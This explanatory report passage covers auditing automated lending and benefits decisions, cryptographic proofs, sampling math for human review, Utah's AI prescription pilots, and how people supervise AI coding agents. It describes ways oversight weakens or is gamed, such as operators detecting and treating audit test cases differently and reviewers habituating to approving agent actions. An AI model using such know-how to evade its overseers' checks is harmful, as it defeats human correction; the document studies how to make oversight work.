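Correcting the forecast from 10% to 14% improves the score only slightly, while distinguishing the safer half of borrowers from the riskier half improves it more. The score also depends on how common defaults are. A lender with a 1% default rate would score 0.0099 by forecasting 1% for everyone, so an auditor should compare models only on the same borrowers.

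An overall figure can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of defaulting, and 100 of them default. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but those 100 might include 25 of the 100 recent arrivals in the country and only 75 of the other 900 people.

The bank could improve its score by leaving out its worst forecasts. But if it commits to its forecasts by recording them all in its chained log before anyone knows the outcome, an auditor can check that none has disappeared or changed.

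### Forecasts that are hard to check

The bank's forecasts are harder to score than hurricane forecasts because the bank only finds out whether an applicant repays if it makes the loan. This is called the selective labels problem. The bank rejects applicants whose forecast risk of default is above 10%, so nobody can check those forecasts against what happened, including the one for our applicant.

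A forecast can also change what happens to people the bank accepts. If the bank charges riskier customers more interest, the higher payments may cause some of the defaults that the model predicted. In medicine, acting on a forecast often prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 30 of 100 patients will die with ordinary care. The hospital gives them extra care, and 15 die. The forecast now looks twice as high as it should have been, although it helped save 15 people.

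In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from patient outcomes to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Many of those patients had survived because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on the model to send such patients home could have killed some of them.

Other outcomes take too long to appear. A mortgage may run for 25 years, and the bank will replace its model many times before the loan ends. An auditor can look at missed payments in the first year instead, but a model that predicts those well may still fail to predict what borrowers will do when interest rates rise.

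### Testing from outside and looking inside

An auditor with black-box access can only submit cases and read the answers. This kind of audit is older than machine learning. Kroll and colleagues cite a study in which car dealers offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men, even when all the customers used the same negotiating strategy.

In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran a similar test on Google's advertising, using simulated web users that differed only in their gender setting. After visiting job sites, the male group saw an advertisement for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 a total of 1,852 times, and the female group saw it 318 times. The test showed that the gender setting made a difference, but Kroll and colleagues point out that it could not show how it did so, or whether the result would hold more generally. The advertiser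 might have asked for men, or Google's software might have learned that men clicked more often.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had much better access for a 2019 study of software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They had one hospital's records of the software's input data, its risk scores, and the patients' later health and costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers also knew that the software predicted future medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

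Because the software didn't use race as an input, an outsider who submitted pairs of invented patients, identical except for race, would have found no difference in their scores. The researchers found the problem because they could compare the scores with real patients' health, and could explain it because they knew what the software predicted. The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a remedy.

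Access to source code alone would not have been enough either. Hauer and colleagues note that the code usually leaves out the measures of quality and fairness that the developers used to judge the model. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access. They distinguish it from white-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internal workings, and from "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's test results.

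An operator may also recognise a black-box audit and behave differently during it. Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat official emissions tests, and a lender could similarly treat an auditor's invented applicants better than real ones. The lender can't do this if it has committed to the model the auditor tests and every real decision comes with a proof that the same model produced it.

Auditors with internal access usually need the operator's permission, and the operator can influence what they examine. In 2021 researchers at Northeastern University published an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with computer games, after examining its source code. They found that the software met the standard of fairness between groups that the company had promised. The company had paid for the audit, and some of its staff were co-authors. The audit did not establish whether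 the games identified good employees. Black-box tests reveal less, but outsiders can often run them without the operator's permission.

### What no proof shows

Suppose our applicant's bank keeps a chained log, provides a valid proof with its refusal, and has had an auditor confirm that its model is calibrated. The income of 1,400 euros still came from a payslip that predated the pay rise. The proof shows that the bank's rule gives a refusal for an income of 1,400 euros, but not that the applicant earned that amount.

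The same problem arises when an AI agent collects the data. Song says FlashProve-Next cannot prove that what external tools return is true. If a credit agency sends the agent someone else's debts, every later step can still be correct and provable. Employers and agencies could sign their data digitally, which would show where a wrong figure came from, but the applicant would still need a chance to see the figure and dispute it.

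A proof also does not show that a rule is just. A bank could commit to a rule that adds three points for everyone in a poor district, and prove that it applied the rule without exception. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a rule is good policy. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs to the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could show that a model was trained on particular data, but not that the lending decisions in those data were fair.

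### What would show that these checks work at scale

New York City's experience with compulsory audits is discouraging. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

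The cryptographic methods have mostly run in research prototypes. A convincing trial would put them into several working lenders for a year, with a regulator secretly planting faults:

- changed log entries
- a limit of 9% where the bank had committed to 10%
- a cheaper model in place of the declared one
- forecasts missing from the accuracy report
- wrong incomes in applicants' files

One group of auditors would have only black-box access, a second would have internal access, and a third would have the commitments and proofs as well. The regulator would count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised, and record what the work cost. If a group found all of 300 planted faults of one kind, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. The third group should find nearly every changed log entry and wrong limit, but there is no reason to expect it to do better than the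 second on wrong incomes.

The trial should also count how many applicants, lawyers and consumer groups used the proofs without prompting. If almost none did, the regulator would have to run the checks on every decision itself, which it could automate.

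## How much must a human review, and how can anyone tell the review is real?

The bank would need about 17 clerks to review its 400 daily refusals carefully. Larger organisations run out of reviewers even if each review is short. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. The reviews would take about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight hours without a break. If reviewers can concentrate for only six hours a day, the office needs 139.

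The office could instead review a random sample, or only the cases the system is uncertain about. To compare these options, suppose the system gets 1% of decisions wrong, or 100 a day. Reviewers overturn half of the wrong decisions they see and 1% of the right ones. The 1,000 decisions the system is least certain about contain 60 of the 100 errors.

| What people review | Cases a day | Reviewers | Wrong decisions left |
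|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Every decision | 10,000 | 104 | 149 |
| The least certain decisions | 1,000 | 10 or 11 | 79 |
| A random sample | 300 | About 3 | 101 |

Reviewing everything does worst here because reviewers correct 50 errors and add 99. If they overturned only one in 1,000 correct decisions, full review would leave 60 errors, and reviewing only the uncertain cases would leave 71. The office would then pay more than 90 extra people to correct 11 more errors a day. That might be worth it if each error left a family without an income.

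The random sample is meant to show the office how often the system is wrong, so that somebody can repair the system. Reviewing the sample corrects almost no errors by itself.

### What a random sample can find

If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1%, a sample of about 300 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But an error in the sample is useful only if the reviewer notices it. If reviewers notice half of the errors, they will find one in only 0.5% of decisions, so the office needs about 600 cases. Reviewing that many takes 50 hours of work a day, enough for six or seven people. The sample size can be estimated by dividing 3 by the share of decisions with an error that reviewers would notice, here 3 / 0.005.

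The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage. Six hundred cases are only 6% of the office's decisions. A small agency that checks 10% of its 200 monthly decisions reviews 20 cases, and the chance that at least one of them contains an error is 18%.

Finding one error shows that the system is imperfect, but not how often it errs. If 300 thoroughly checked cases contain three errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. Ordinary reviewers also flag correct decisions. In a sample of 600 decisions, six of them wrong, they would flag about three of the wrong ones and about six correct ones, so someone has to investigate every flag properly before blaming the system.

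The office can get more from a sample by drawing it from a group where errors are concentrated. Suppose all 100 errors affect the 500 people who recently arrived in the country. One in five of their cases is then wrong, and checking about 30 cases from this group would give reviewers a 95% chance of noticing an error. But the office has to suspect the group beforehand, and most of the people wrongly refused that day will still be outside the sample. Sampling alone is therefore a poor safeguard for decisions that nobody can reverse.

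### Cases the system passes on

A rule for passing cases to a person weighs the benefit of a review against its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *W* the cost of a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a review. As before, *c* is the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong answer and *f* the chance that they overturn a right one. A review is worthwhile if

*W* × [(1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *f*] > *R*

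The term in brackets is the chance that the review corrects an error minus the chance that it adds one. If a wrong decision costs 200 euros, a review costs 3 euros, *c* is 50% and *f* is 1%, the office should send every case with *p* below about 95% to a reviewer. C. K. Chow derived a simpler version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters.

For a loan, the important uncertainty is whether the applicant's risk is really above the limit. A small correction could bring a forecast of 12% below a 10% limit, but a forecast of 40% would need a large one. The bank might therefore send forecasts between 8% and 12% to a human reviewer and let the software decide the rest.

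The rule's weakness is that *p* comes from the system itself, which can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The background check that mixed up Catherine Taylor with other people may well have had high confidence, since the records it found were real. In the example above, 40 of the 100 errors are high-confidence mistakes, and the rule never sends them to a human reviewer.

The office could look for errors in a random sample of the 9,000 cases it does not pass on. Because errors are rarer there, the sample would need about 1,350 cases for a 95% chance that reviewers notice at least one error. The office should also let the people affected ask for a review, because they may know that a payslip is out of date.

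Cases that are difficult for the system may be difficult for people too, which lowers *c* and raises *f*. An understaffed organisation can reduce its workload by lowering the confidence threshold below which the system passes cases to a person. Auditors should check that threshold as carefully as they check the bank's 10%.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) that Utah had approved Nolla Health's AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. The system chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels for adults whose acne is not severe. Physicians will check less of its work as the pilot progresses.

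Published accounts of the stages differ. The schedule in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) depends on patient numbers, while the general conditions in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* depend on performance:

| Stage | Schedule reported for Nolla | Utah's general conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
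| 2 | For 500 patients, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions daily | After at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases, physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month, and every reported side effect or disagreement |

A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18. The physician moves from being "in the loop" in stage 1 to being "on the loop" in stage 2.

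The state wants pilots to advance "on evidence, not on schedule", but a hundred patients would be weak evidence. A system with a long-run physician agreement rate of only 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. The check on hard stops is even weaker. If ten of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system blocks all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such patients in wider use.

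Agreement also does not show that a prescription is right. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Clinicians who see the AI's choice first may agree out of automation bias, and the disagreements could be harmless differences of taste or dangerous mistakes. The state would have better evidence for leaving stage 1 if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and if the system were tested on invented patients who should trigger each hard stop. Before moving to review of only a sample of prescriptions, the state should also know how patients fared, including how many had side effects or needed another treatment.

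In Utah's earlier pilot of an AI that renews existing prescriptions, the company Doctronic graded disagreements between its system and clinicians by risk, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate", according to an early update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, the office had no reports of serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

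The state later tightened the conditions for Doctronic's second phase. Originally the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is sensible because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence that Doctronic will handle antidepressants well.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked in March 2026 for the Doctronic pilot to stop. In July, doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, but the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

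In Utah, a company must also report a severe side effect or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. A gradual decline in quality would not trigger this rule, so a minimum agreement rate in the later stages would be useful.

Each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even if no physician has seen it. This makes a person accountable to the patient, but the physician could become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system's errors despite having little control over it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reduces that risk by forbidding Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude its own liability for harm.

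### People who supervise AI agents

Software developers have more experience than most people in supervising AI that acts on its own. A coding agent writes programs and asks permission to run commands or open files as it works. The developer can check the finished code, but some of the agent's actions leave no trace in it, such as deleting data or reading a file of passwords.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger was evidently not enough to prevent it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people rarely exaggerate their carelessness,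 so the true figure may be higher.

People's reviewing habits can change with repetition. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Over the same months, approval of human developers' proposals in the same projects fell.

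Reviewers may have approved more because the agents got better. All four main agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. But the proposals did not get shorter, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also reduced their comments the most. That fits with reviewers paying less attention, but reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would also comment less.

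Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents damages the abilities it requires. People who mostly approve an agent's actions get less practice at the task and find it harder to recognise a mistake. The paper proposes that developers build in pauses at important moments, and that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them regular work without AI. These proposals draw on decades of research on automation, but the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents.

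One small field study did change the work and observe the effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and lonely, and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. The researchers then added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. The filter made the work more interesting and sharing created a sense of community, but the tutors still doubted their impact. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once, a problem that interface design could not fix. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not whether they caught more errors.

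Another approach is to require fewer approvals. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A bank's agent could read a credit file and draft a refusal letter without asking for approval, since a clerk can still delete the draft, but need approval for the consequential step of sending it. The clerk would then see one request per applicant instead of ten.

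### Four tests of a reviewer

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Measuring that directly takes a trial like the one described earlier, so organisations need simpler tests for everyday use.

The most direct way to test whether review is real is to plant errors. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The benefits office could put wrong decisions into the reviewers' queue, count how many the reviewers overturn, and make sure none takes effect. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The office must also count how many correct decisions reviewers overturn, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

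Planting errors can make reviewers look better than they are. At five minutes a case, a reviewer sees 96 cases a day and about one real error. Planting one error a day doubles the number of errors, and people are less likely to miss things that appear more often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. An employer could also plant errors that nobody would miss, such as an applicant aged 200. It would be better for an outsider to choose the planted errors from real mistakes found on appeal.

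Override rates are cheaper to collect, but they mean little without knowing which decisions were wrong. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong:

| | Wrong decisions overturned | Right decisions overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 8 of 10 | 2 of 990 | 1% |
| Careless clerk | 0 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 1% |

An override rate of zero over many months is suspicious, unless the system is nearly perfect. But if managers set a target of 1%, clerks can meet it by overturning any ten cases in every thousand.

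Time per case is more reliable for detecting a false review than for confirming a real one. Nobody can read a payslip and three bank statements in 28 seconds, but a clerk who leaves a file open for twenty minutes may be doing something else. In the study of code reviews, the typical time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, probably because proposals waited longer in a queue. A log of which documents the clerk opened is more informative, though a clerk can open a document without reading it.

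A reviewer may even hand the work to a second AI. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) mentions that several contractors OpenAI hired to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. Planted errors might not reveal this, because the second AI could catch them. If it catches them reliably, the organisation could use it openly and give people other work.

McClune's main complaint is that the law requires someone who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person for doing so. An investigator could check whether clerks who often override get worse appraisals than equally accurate colleagues, and whether supervisors quietly reverse their decisions. A written promise of protection means little if explaining an override takes ten minutes and the clerk has a target of 400 files a day. Protection should still let employers tell reviewers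 when their overrides are poor, because most of the bail judges who departed from the algorithm did worse than it did.

### Whether the law should require such tests

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended requiring randomised trials of human oversight before high-risk systems could be sold, as part of the checks they must pass. If reviewers could not prevent a system's biases, it said, nobody should use the system in that form. It also said the Act should acknowledge that human oversight may sometimes be impossible. The proposed trial requirement resembles Green's demand for proof before use, but it would also cover private companies. Article 14 as adopted requires no such trial.

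A trial before sale would test the provider's reviewers under the provider's conditions. It could show that a screen is badly designed, but not that a particular bank gives its clerks only thirty seconds per file. The bank would have to test its own clerks, which it could do with little effort by planting errors in their files.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that regulators can check any of this well. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system. That ability does not show in the system's output, and it declines when the system is so good that people rarely need to use it. In Bauer's view, a regulator can verify that ability "no better than a client can". The regulator can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would notice a mistake.

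Bauer's alternative is a contract in which the company promises to pay if its oversight fails. That promise would be expensive for a company whose reviewers only click "confirm". The payment has to exceed the loss, because customers cannot always prove the failure. If they can prove it half the time, the promised payment for a loss of 1,000 euros must be 2,000 euros. The company must also have the money, and courts must be willing to enforce a payment above the actual loss. English courts sometimes do so to protect a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as one. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the argument is based on a mathematical model, not a study of real contracts.

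The model also treats the ability to override as unobservable to outsiders, but they can partly test it by planting errors. A regulator with access to the bank's queue could insert 50 wrong refusals without warning and see how many the clerks overturn. The regulator would have to repeat the test after every major update, because clerks who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.
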